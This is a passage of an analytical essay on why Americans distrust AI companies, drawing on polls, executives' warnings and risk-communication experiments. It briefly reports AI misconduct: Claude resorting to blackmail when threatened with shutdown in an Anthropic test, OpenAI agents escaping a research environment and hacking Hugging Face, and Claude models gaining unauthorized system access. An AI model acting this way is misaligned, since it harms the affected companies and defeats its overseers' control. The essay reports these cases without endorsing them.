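These concerns also shape what people want from the government. Anthropic asked how heavily the government should be involved in eight areas. A majority wanted it to have more than a minimal role in only two of them, privacy (56 percent) and child safety (52 percent).

Yet a parent who expects AI to endanger children online may blame the adults who misuse it more than the company that made it. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own. People worried about misuse may also blame the companies for not preventing it, but Quinnipiac's question doesn't separate those who do from those who don't.

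### Data centers and promised benefits

Opposition to AI data centers has grown faster than any other complaint. Annenberg found that 49 percent of Americans opposed new ones in their area in February and March 2026, and 61 percent did by the summer. In Quinnipiac's polls, opposition rose from 65 percent in March to 72 percent in September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In the March poll, 72 percent of opponents cited electricity costs, 64 percent cited water use, and 41 percent cited noise.

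This anger seems to have grown independently of people's opinion of AI in general. Annenberg's measure of opposition rose 12 points, while the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a change within sampling error. Heavy users of AI opposed local data centers about as often as people who never used it (60 and 64 percent). A fight over power bills and water could still damage trust in the company that wants to build, and Annenberg's question about harm to the country doesn't measure that.

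Some of the opposition reflects doubts about who benefits. Climate Power (2026), a group that campaigns for clean energy, asked people which of two statements came closer to their view. Forty-nine percent chose the statement that tax breaks leave the community with new burdens and too little relief, while 16 percent chose the statement that data centers generate tax revenue that lowers local residents' bills. Both statements gave a full argument, but 35 percent of respondents weren't sure, and a poll by an advocacy group deserves some caution.

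Many people still hope AI will bring large benefits. In the Public Record, 48 percent put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and medical research is the only one of Annenberg's 13 areas where more people expect good than harm (57 to 16 percent). People are less hopeful about effects closer to their own lives. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) found that 47 percent expect AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, while 10 percent expect AI to improve it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 52 percent of people in households with incomes above $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 26 percent of those in households below $50,000.

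These figures are consistent with the idea that companies have promised cures and delivered higher electricity bills, but they are equally consistent with most people having expected little from the start. Many users already report a benefit. Among American adults, 30 percent say chatbots help their productivity and 5 percent say they hurt it.

### Distrust carried over from social media

Some distrust of AI companies may predate them. Anthropic observes that the most common fears all have precedents in earlier technology, such as dependency on smartphones and misinformation on social media. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), social media companies had net trust of −23 on using AI responsibly, nine points below AI companies.

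The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports on a survey for CNBC of Americans aged 18 to 34. More than three-quarters did not trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI. About 70 percent distrusted Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the same share distrusted Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta.

Young people's distrust of AI executives could be a legacy of social media even if Zuckerberg does not score worst, because those who see all three men as the same kind of executive would distrust them about equally. Morning Consult found that most adults have no opinion of Anthropic as a brand, so many of the young people who rejected Amodei were probably judging the type of executive they took him to be.

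Distrust also extends beyond technology. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about health care fell from 26 to 16 percent, according to AP-NORC. AI companies can't have caused much of that decline, and whatever did may also be lowering trust in them.

### Knowledge, use and trust

Under the deficit model, people who know more about AI should trust its makers more. Whether the evidence supports this depends on how knowledge is defined.

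People who use AI more tend to view it more favorably. Annenberg found that 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 40 percent of light users and 29 percent of heavy users. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. Having heard a lot about AI made no difference once they accounted for use. Anthropic found that the 6 percent of Americans who used AI daily for both work and private life were more trusting of every institution, including AI companies. But they supported government involvement at about the national rate (74 percent compared with 71). Nearly two-thirds of these users described themselves as early adopters of technology, so their enthusiasm may well have come before their use of AI.

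Self-rated knowledge gives a more awkward result. Quinnipiac's March poll broke its answers down by how much people felt they knew about AI:

| | A great deal | A good amount | Just some | Hardly anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 25% | 26% | 19% | 12% |
| Very concerned about AI | 50% | 39% | 35% | 31% |
| AI's leaders represent my interests | 9% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
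| AI's leaders do not represent my interests | 64% | 55% | 43% | 29% |
| Don't know enough to say | 27% | 36% | 50% | 69% |

People who feel well informed about AI trust its answers more and worry about it more. When asked whether AI's leaders represent them, they differ from people who feel less informed mainly in being more likely to have an opinion. Among those with an opinion, 88 percent of people who feel best informed and 97 percent of those who feel least informed said the leaders do not represent them. If undecided people learned more and came to answer like those who already feel informed, the leaders would gain about seven critics for every supporter.

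The Future of Life Institute tested respondents with 16 questions about what AI can already do. The 15 percent who scored lowest most often wanted technology companies to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, while high scorers preferred international scientific organizations. Of the high scorers, 79 percent thought the possibility of human extinction was a good reason not to build AI that far exceeds human ability, compared with 48 percent of the low scorers.

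The quiz is biased toward this result, because its correct answers included that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who follow news about AI's dangers would score well and also worry. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert had views closer to those of the low scorers, with 46 percent supporting unrestricted development.

Comparisons over time don't support the deficit model either. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26 percent in 2022 to about half in 2026. Concern about AI also rose over the same period.

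Experts' views are a good test of whether distrust comes from a lack of knowledge. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used 2024 surveys to compare 5,410 American adults with 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
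| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in my life | 55% | 57% |

Experts are more than three times as likely as the public to expect good from AI, but about as likely to doubt AI companies. Among experts at private companies, 39 percent had little or no confidence in responsible AI development, compared with 60 percent of those at universities. Company experts may be more confident because they know their industry's efforts better, or because they have a stake in thinking well of them.

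The experts who replied do not represent everyone in the field, and the conferences covered ethics and policy as well as engineering. Still, experts and the public differ by four points on the companies and 39 points on the technology, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ignorance causes distrust of the companies. The 47-country study fits the same pattern. It found that people who know more about AI trust it more, but that finding concerned trust in the systems rather than the companies.

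### Company conduct

Critics cite the companies' past actions as well as people's fears. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team studying how to control AI more capable than humans, and in 2024 it dissolved the team. Jan Leike, a co-leader of the team, resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for candidates who favor light regulation. That August the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him, which the company disputes. A month later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had copied from pirate sites.

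The most serious incidents came in July 2026. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 9, Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) had asked the public for its hardest questions about AI. Three weeks later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

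Quinnipiac polled in March and again in late September, before and after these events. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55 percent in March and 53 percent in September. The margin of error on that change is about 4.8 points, so the polls show no sign of a shift, although they could have missed a small one. Answers to a question about data centers changed by seven points between the same two polls, which shows that the method can detect a change in opinion.

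Trust in AI companies may have changed anyway. Quinnipiac asked about trust in the leaders only in September, and the CNBC survey of young adults, also taken after the incidents, has no earlier results for comparison. Views on the pace of AI seem steady. In February, about two-thirds of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too fast. In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 percent said much the same in an AP-NORC poll. The two polls offered different answer choices, so comparing them could miss a small change.

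The six months also included a midterm campaign and calls from AI executives for a slowdown, which may have had their own effects on trust. If the September numbers had jumped, no one could have attributed the jump to the incidents alone.

### Why stated reasons are not causes

The most common fear about AI is not necessarily the main reason people distrust AI companies, as The Public Record's totals show. Sixty-four percent of respondents worried about job loss, and only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI develops. Even if everyone in that 15 percent came from the 36 percent who did not report this worry, 21 of every 36 people in the latter group, or 58 percent, would still not have trusted the companies. Most people without the most common fear must therefore withhold trust for some other reason, or for none they could name.

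Job loss was the top fear among Democrats (67 percent) and Republicans (62 percent), in every state, and in homes with and without children. Because this fear is so evenly spread, it can explain little about why some groups trust AI companies more than others, although it might help explain why trust is low everywhere.

People are also poor at identifying their own reasons. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair farthest to the right, but when asked why, none of them mentioned its position. Similarly, a poll respondent who ticks "job loss" may be choosing the most respectable-sounding reason for a dislike that came from somewhere else. The fear of becoming dependent on AI may be an example. Anthropic found that about a fifth of the people worried about dependency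 would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of the unworried. The worry therefore seldom comes from the experience of being dependent.

Distrust could also cause the privacy fears that appear to explain it, since someone who already thinks the companies are greedy will readily believe that they mishandle data. Correlations between trust and use have the same weakness, and a third factor could also cause both. For example, a person who likes novelty will try chatbots early and think well of their makers, and Annenberg's adjustments for age or income don't account for temperament.

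Experiments that randomly assign people to receive some information, or to use a chatbot for a month, would do better, as would surveys that interview the same people before and after an event. Opinion researchers can rarely arrange the event, but they can at least ask the trust question often enough to have a recent result when one happens.

### Remedies

Americans agree far more about the remedies than about the reasons for distrust. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Forty-seven percent wanted companies to slow down, and another 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In an Annenberg survey, 68 percent, including 58 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate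 AI.

Support this broad usually weakens once people learn a policy's drawbacks and who would write it. Quinnipiac did mention one drawback, slower development, but it didn't say who would write the standards or give any argument against them. Competing goals weaken the consensus less than one might expect. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China.

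People want an outside check on AI companies but don't much like the institution that would normally provide it. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, asked on the 80,000 Hours podcast, "Who's supposed to do it then?" Survey respondents tend to prefer someone with expertise and no stake. Independent experts were the most trusted group in the Public Record. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations all ranked above technology companies as judges of whether and how to develop advanced AI.

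The day before Quinnipiac released its September poll, President Trump announced an agreement under which AI companies would police themselves through voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments. Quinnipiac had finished interviewing by then. These assessments resemble the check that respondents favored, but Quinnipiac had asked them about a requirement, and a company can abandon a voluntary measure when it becomes expensive.

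Anthropic's respondents chose their top three ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity. Legal liability for harm was chosen by 47 percent, putting safety before growth by 44 percent, independent watchdogs with real power by 29 percent, and slowing development for safety by 27 percent. All four would restrain companies or make harm expensive for them, and none would require a company to explain itself better or listen more.

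People also want businesses to be more open. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 76 percent said businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, and 74 percent said the government was not doing enough to regulate it. The poll did not ask people whether they would prefer transparency or regulation. Dialogue requires more than transparency. A bank could satisfy the demand for transparency by telling customers when a machine had rejected their loan, without asking what they thought of the practice.

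Outside checks would also affect trust differently from conversation. If a company had to pass an independent test before releasing a model, and pay for the damage if the test missed something, the public would have less need to trust it. People could therefore get the remedies they favor and still think no better of AI executives than they do now.

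## Whether warnings from AI leaders lowered trust

Several prominent people in technology blame the public's distrust on the industry's leaders, who have warned for years that AI could destroy jobs or even end humanity. On this view, the public believed them. If this view is right, Clark's proposal that companies speak more openly about their fears would lower trust further.

### The case against the warnings

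Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the training company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*, a letter prompted by new Edelman and Pew surveys, that hype about AI's danger "has done real damage to trust in our field". He thought much of it came from leading AI companies that compared their technology to nuclear weapons to make it seem extraordinarily powerful. He suspected that some also wanted laws to hold back competitors, such as open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

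Ng's main example was an Anthropic experiment in which Claude resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown. Skilled researchers had worked hard to corner the model, but Ng thought the CBS program 60 Minutes left viewers believing that such behavior arose naturally.

Ng wanted the industry to tell the truth about AI's benefits and harms and to stop exaggerating either. His letter contains some evidence against its own thesis, because the fears he described hearing were not about the end of the world. Artists feared for the value of their work, students faced a hard job market, and parents worried about what chatbots tell their children.

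David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's AI adviser, first blamed outside campaigners. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to manufacture distrust. The money came largely from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and includes many people worried about AI catastrophe. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of such campaign groups. Her map shows who funds the groups, but not whether they changed anyone's mind.

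By March 2026 Sacks was also blaming the executives. He said on the All-In podcast, which he co-hosts, that they were "scaring the bejesus out of the public", according to the transcript in StationLM's *Iran War, Oil Shock, Off Ramps, AI's Revenue Explosion and PR Nightmare* (2026). He added that Hollywood had made many dystopian films about AI and that scare stories get more attention than heartwarming ones.

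Another host, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, linked the executives' messages to protests against data centers, which grew from a handful in 2023 to a national movement. He said that about 40 percent of the contested projects are canceled. Palihapitiya has a stake in the matter because he is building a large data center in Arizona. A simpler explanation for the timing of the protests is that companies were proposing many more data centers. Opponents mostly cite electricity and water, and Annenberg's surveys found that opposition grew while general pessimism about AI did not.

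Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the rhetoric of AI's critics. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a firebomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home, and police found a manifesto that warned of human extinction. Lehane responded that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*). He criticized both "doomers" for a dark view of humanity and people who promise a future of beach houses and watercolors. His remedy was to explain better why AI will be good for families, which again follows the deficit model.

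One violent person's actions are poor evidence of public opinion. Around the same time, someone with a local grievance fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center, and left a sign reading "no data centers". Lehane's account also omits his own industry's role. Gizmodo replied that AI executives had themselves told the public their product could destroy the world, as much to sell it as to make a prediction.

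Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, suggests how a warning could backfire even if everyone believes it is honest. By the 1930s airlines kept mountains and night flights out of their advertisements because they reminded people of crashes. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by stressing its security during a wave of terrorist threats. After a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie in 1988, the industry stopped using the word "safe". On this account, Anthropic makes people think AI is dangerous every time it calls itself the safe AI company.

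The analogy is imperfect because the bombing discredited reassurances that Pan Am itself had given, which makes the case at least as much a warning against promising safety as against admitting danger. Airlines could also stop talking about safety because government inspectors and accident investigators were dealing with it, whereas American AI companies have no regulator of that kind.

### Amodei's reply

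In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker publicly urged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to be a more positive advocate for his industry, arguing that his warnings had fed the backlash. Amodei answered on August 15 with a long post on X. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s Not an AI Pessimist* quotes his claim that his messages had been "about equally balanced between risks and benefits". He has written a major essay on each, and he blamed social media clips for making him sound gloomier than he is.

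Amodei accepted that the public dislikes AI and called this a big problem, but he denied that he or any other AI leader was the main cause. In the central passage, reproduced on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), he described "a crisis of trust" that goes back decades. He wrote that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of always looking for new ways to cheat them, and that AI is only the latest case. He argued that a cheerful marketing campaign would fail because most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, is that they have not yet delivered on their big promises.

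Amodei would talk honestly about risks until there are results. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) quotes his conclusion that, for public credibility, honesty "is no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring risks that people instinctively understand are real.

The claim about old distrust has some support. Edelman recorded a fall in American trust in AI companies, and a fall in trust in the whole technology sector matched most of it. But distrust that is decades old cannot by itself explain why American concern jumped so suddenly between late 2022 and the summer of 2023.

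Amodei's claim about honesty applies only to risks that people already sense. Job loss is surely one, since workers have feared machines for two centuries, but extinction may not be. Ng believes that the companies gave people the idea of extinction. If he is right, they might have avoided some distrust by not talking about it. Amodei offered no evidence that the public would have worried about extinction without the companies' warnings. He also has an obvious interest in the answer, as do Baker and Sacks, who invest in technology.

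### Warnings as strategy

Other critics focus more on why companies issue the warnings than on how the warnings affected the public. Suspicion about motives matters for trust because a listener who takes a warning as a sales pitch will not credit its author with integrity.

One suspected motive for the warnings is money. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* argues that portraying AI as immensely powerful, even dangerous, suggests that only a few companies can build it safely. This message appeals to investors and frightens consumers. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. Palihapitiya thinks that founders test different messages on investors and that "doomerism" raised the most money.

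But the fear predates the fundraising. According to Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, Altman said in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. In the same sentence he predicted "great companies" in the meantime, so the remark is consistent with both readings. Paul Keary, who runs the consulting firm Teneo, told Axios that some executives defend the warnings as genuine concern.

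The second suspicion is regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. A company frightens the public, the public demands rules, and only large companies can afford to follow them. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* applies this to Amodei's proposal that the government be able to block advanced models that fail independent safety tests. Sacks called such an agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers and are known for long queues. In Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a summary of a later All-In episode, Sacks predicts that regulators will apply safety standards that open models cannot meet by design.

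Amodei answered this charge in his post, writing that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He cited California's AI safety law, SB 53, which Anthropic supported and which exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic also favors stricter tests for the most advanced models than for less advanced ones. He argued that AI concentrates power anyway, because better models need more computing power, and that fair institutions can restrain the companies that have it.

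Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, adds that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they face food safety rules. Exemptions for small firms weaken the charge of regulatory capture but don't fully answer it. A small firm that succeeds will outgrow its exemption, and a freely downloadable model may be unable to pass a test that assumes its maker can control how people use it.

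The third suspicion is that the warnings divert attention from current problems. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that tobacco companies fought regulation by asking for more research into present harm, whereas AI executives drew attention to possible future catastrophes while politicians were debating discrimination, deepfakes and the European Union's AI Act. In September 2023 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the words of an industry-backed statement on extinction and praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later she pushed to weaken the Act.

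This sequence does not prove there was a plan, and Kayser-Bril concedes that a secret agreement among the executives is unlikely. He also treats a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development as part of the strategy, although the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organized it and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024.

These suspicions imply different things about the public. Regulatory capture works only if the warnings frighten voters, so Sacks has to believe they did. If executives wanted the public to worry about catastrophe instead of discrimination or fake images, they failed, since misinformation and lost jobs remain near the top of what Americans say worries them. They may have had more success distracting lawmakers. If the aim was to raise money, the warnings didn't need to affect the public, and its fear is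 a side effect.

### Timing

If warnings lower trust, opinion should worsen after prominent ones. No pollster has asked about trust in AI companies often enough to check this properly. The nearest substitute is Pew's question about whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Warning | Last reading before | First reading after |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (August 2023) |
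| Amodei on entry-level office jobs, May 2025 | 51% (August 2024) | 50% (June 2025) |
| Comments by several executives, early 2026 | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |

The jump in concern in the first row appears to support Ng strongly, but Pew took no reading between December and August, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came before the statement on extinction risk. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed that one-sentence statement, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same eight months included most of ChatGPT's first year, the release of GPT-4, a much stronger model, and the open letter calling for a pause. Millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time and saw what it could do to homework or office work.

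Concern did not rise in the same way after the later warnings. It was no higher in Pew's 2025 interviews, about two weeks after Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Nor did it rise by more than sampling error over the following year, despite similar predictions from Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, and others. Ng could reply that people can be newly frightened only once and that the damage was done by 2025, which the data in the table cannot rule out.

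The stable average also hides a rise among adults under 30, to whom a warning about entry-level jobs most applies. Half of the rise since 2024 had happened by June 2025, about two weeks after Amodei's prediction, so the prediction can hardly have caused much of that half, though it may have contributed to the rest. A hard job market for graduates would produce the same pattern even without warnings from executives.

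A louder warning than any of these came on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that his post had 142 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance of this within a decade above 10 percent. Senators of both parties called for action.

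Yet Quinnipiac's poll later that month found Americans no more likely than in March to expect harm from AI in their daily lives. The warnings evidently influenced politicians faster than the public. The poll result does not rule out greater fear of long-term harm, since a person can fear extinction in ten years and still expect a useful chatbot tomorrow. It also does not show whether trust in AI leaders fell.

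### Countries

Sacks's best-known piece of evidence is a survey in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He took the gap as proof that "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate. On the podcast he called distrust "very much a US specific problem", though he then said that Western Europe was pessimistic too.

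The gap is older than the warnings that he and Ng complain about. Ipsos, which conducted the survey behind those figures, had asked the same question in a round published in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. In that round, 78 percent of Chinese and 35 percent of American respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks. The gap was 43 points then and 44 points in the survey Sacks cited. The American share rose by four points during the years of the loudest warnings.

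Earlier influences, such as Hollywood films, could still have contributed to the gap. So could China's rapid growth, which has given many people there good experiences of new technology, and the Chinese government's control of the news. Because the two countries differ in so many ways, comparing them provides almost no evidence about whether executives' warnings lowered trust.

Britain is a better comparison because its people read English, have a free press and had access to the same warnings, and Hassabis runs his laboratory from London. Yet British trust in AI and in ChatGPT rose in the Edelman and Morning Consult surveys, while American trust barely moved. This suggests that exposure to English-language warnings is not enough on its own to lower trust. However, no pollster has measured how many people in each country heard the warnings, and British trust might have risen further without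 them.

### What people say worries them

Pollsters tend to offer lists of harms, so people who distrust AI companies can rarely name executives' statements as the reason. They mostly choose harms that affect their own lives. Job loss, dependence on AI and misinformation were the top concerns in Anthropic's survey. VandeHei and Allen wrote that until September the backlash had centered on tangible problems, such as lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the same objection to Sacks in Roytburg's article, saying that the harms people fear (cheating, bias and unemployment) "are not the ones the billionaires talk about".

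That is true of extinction but not of employment. Amodei and Suleyman have made some of the starkest predictions about office jobs. People often remember a claim after they have forgotten who made it, so a worker who tells a pollster about job loss may be repeating Amodei's prediction without knowing it.

In Annenberg's data, people who had heard a lot about AI did not expect more harm from it than others did, once the researchers accounted for respondents' own use of AI. This counts against the idea that publicity alone turned people hostile, since news that spread the executives' fears should have made those who heard more of it expect more harm. The measure is crude, because hearing a lot about AI includes hearing about new products as well as dangers, and the answers concern the technology more than the companies.

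### Warnings and disclosures of failure

Nearly all of this dispute is about forecasts, and the critics mostly accept disclosures of failure. Ng asks the industry to speak truthfully about harms such as biased answers and deepfakes, and Sacks wants companies to share what they learn about safety in papers and at conferences. Their dispute over Anthropic's blackmail experiment is about whether it was a disclosure. Claude behaved badly, but only in a situation that researchers had designed, and Sacks objects that they tried more than 200 prompts to produce an alarming result. A company that publishes such a test without stressing how it was set up is issuing a warning rather than reporting a finding.

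OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack was a clearer case. In August 2026, as Kahn reported, the company explained that its models had broken out of a controlled research environment and hacked another firm. It had paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold. It was also monitoring its models' written reasoning more closely and tightening limits on their internet access.

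The public can check this kind of candor more easily than a prediction. Hugging Face knew whether the attack had happened and could have contradicted a false account, whereas no outsider can check a 10 percent chance of extinction. OpenAI also gave something up by pausing. But it could not easily have stayed silent about an attack on someone else, so it deserves less credit for openness than if it had volunteered a failure nobody would have found. No poll isolates the disclosure's effect on trust.

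### The charge of selective candor

Some critics accuse the companies of being honest with some audiences and not others. On October 5, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing, the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei that he did not understand how the company could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* that the letter cited Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

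In his letter, Moreno objects to a contradiction more than to concealment. He took his quotations from public statements, which investors could read as easily as anyone else, and he found it hard to believe that a company could mean such warnings and go on building. He wanted Amodei to talk more about national security and did not ask for more candor. VandeHei and Allen argue more generally that if executives say AI may become vastly more powerful, people ask why they are racing to build it, and critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". Amodei's standard answer is that less careful competitors would otherwise get there first.

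Changes of tone are better evidence of selectivity. Ma notes that Amodei, after predicting the loss of half of entry-level office jobs, had begun to describe AI as multiplying workers' output, and that Altman also softened his message as both companies prepared to sell shares. But the softer line could have been an honest correction, because the evidence on jobs had also changed. American employers added 178,000 jobs in March 2026, and a survey of 6,000 executives found that the vast majority had seen little effect from AI. Amodei also continued to speak about other dangers despite the coming share sale. In mid-September he told CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks and that "we need to slow down".

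Clark's record is less consistent. At a forum on AI security in Washington in May 2024, Senator Cory Booker asked him an open question about policy, and Clark answered that the greatest risk was America failing to use AI. He wanted tests for models that could help hostile groups do harm but thought existing law could mostly handle the rest, and in that answer he did not mention AI escaping human control. The next year he told an audience of insiders in Berkeley that he was deeply afraid. He may have become more worried as the systems improved. But if he already had this fear in 2024, he should have mentioned it to Booker, because senators, unlike a conference audience, can pass laws.

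Rumors of private messages are harder to judge. Baker claimed that several people he trusted had told him Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's communications chief, called this "complete and utter nonsense". A year earlier, Anthropic had told Fortune (2025) that Amodei never claimed only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI, and that he wanted transparency rules to cover every developer, including Anthropic.

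Outsiders cannot determine what Amodei said at a dinner, but they can read what Anthropic tells investors. A company selling shares in the United States must describe the material risks to its business, and buyers can sue if it misleads them. Comparing those disclosures with speeches by Anthropic's executives would test for selective candor more fairly than comparing one speech with another.

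## Experiments on candor about risk

Polls alone can't show the effect of an executive's warning, because the warning always reaches the public alongside new products, elections and other news. Experiments remove most of that difficulty. Researchers randomly divide a sample into groups, give each group a different message and ask everyone the same questions afterward. Because the assignment is random, any difference in answers too large to be luck must come from the messages.

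A message about risk can change how much people worry about harm, accept the technology, trust it, and trust the speaker. When an AI company talks about its own products, it is the speaker. Ng and Amodei are partly arguing about different effects, because a warning can frighten people without making them think less of the person who gave it.

Most of these researchers report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary around their average. If one group's average is 0.2 standard deviations below another's, about 58 percent of its members score below the other group's average, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect. At 0.5 standard deviations, the figure is about 69 percent.

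### Admitting a product's drawbacks

In 2021 health authorities had to decide how openly to discuss the side effects of Covid-19 vaccines. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested different descriptions of a vaccine on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. They randomly assigned people to read either a vague description or an open one that disclosed good or bad features.

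Openness about the vaccine's negative features lowered acceptance of it but raised trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and strengthened belief in conspiracy theories, without increasing acceptance. Michael Bang Petersen, who led the work, said in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that the hesitancy caused by openness is "reason-based", so authorities can still explain why vaccination may be advisable.

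This is the best experimental support for Amodei's claim that honesty about risks is no worse for credibility than silence. But honesty also made fewer people want the product, which is easier for a health authority to accept than for a company that depends on sales.

But the speaker in these experiments was a health authority, whose closest counterpart in AI is a regulator. The closest counterpart to an AI company is a manufacturer such as Pfizer. Listeners may also suspect an AI company of boasting, because critics think talk of extinction makes its product sound powerful, whereas a warning about heart inflammation doesn't make a vaccine more appealing. And a health authority can disclose a rare side effect and still recommend the vaccine without inviting the charge of contradiction that Moreno made against Amodei.

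Balanced messages also seem to help with doubters. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which British adults read either a message meant to persuade them to get a Covid-19 vaccine or one that set out the evidence evenly. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, readers overall found the balanced message no less trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found it slightly more so. A second study, on nuclear power, had similar results. Since most Americans are wary of AI, the doubters' reaction matters more to an AI company than the average reaction. But participants were judging the message, and a company could make its texts more trusted without becoming more trusted itself.

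A newer experiment found the opposite effect on trust in the speaker. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to emphasize that a link between vaccines and autism could not be ruled out, although the evidence shows no such link. LISAvienna, a life-science organization in Vienna, reports that researchers led by the University of Vienna tested the change on 2,989 American adults. The new message reduced willingness to vaccinate and trust in health authorities, according to the University of Erfurt, which took part. CIDRAP's *Words matter* adds that the effect was similar whatever people's politics.

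The CDC message sounded candid but misstated the evidence, so it is a poor test of honesty. It does show that admitting a possible danger doesn't automatically earn trust. Robert Böhm, the lead researcher, advised authorities to explain any uncertainty in the context of the overall research and to add a clear recommendation. AI executives seldom do either when they mention extinction. If Ng is right that they exaggerate, their warnings may resemble the CDC's message more than Petersen's.

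### Admitting uncertainty

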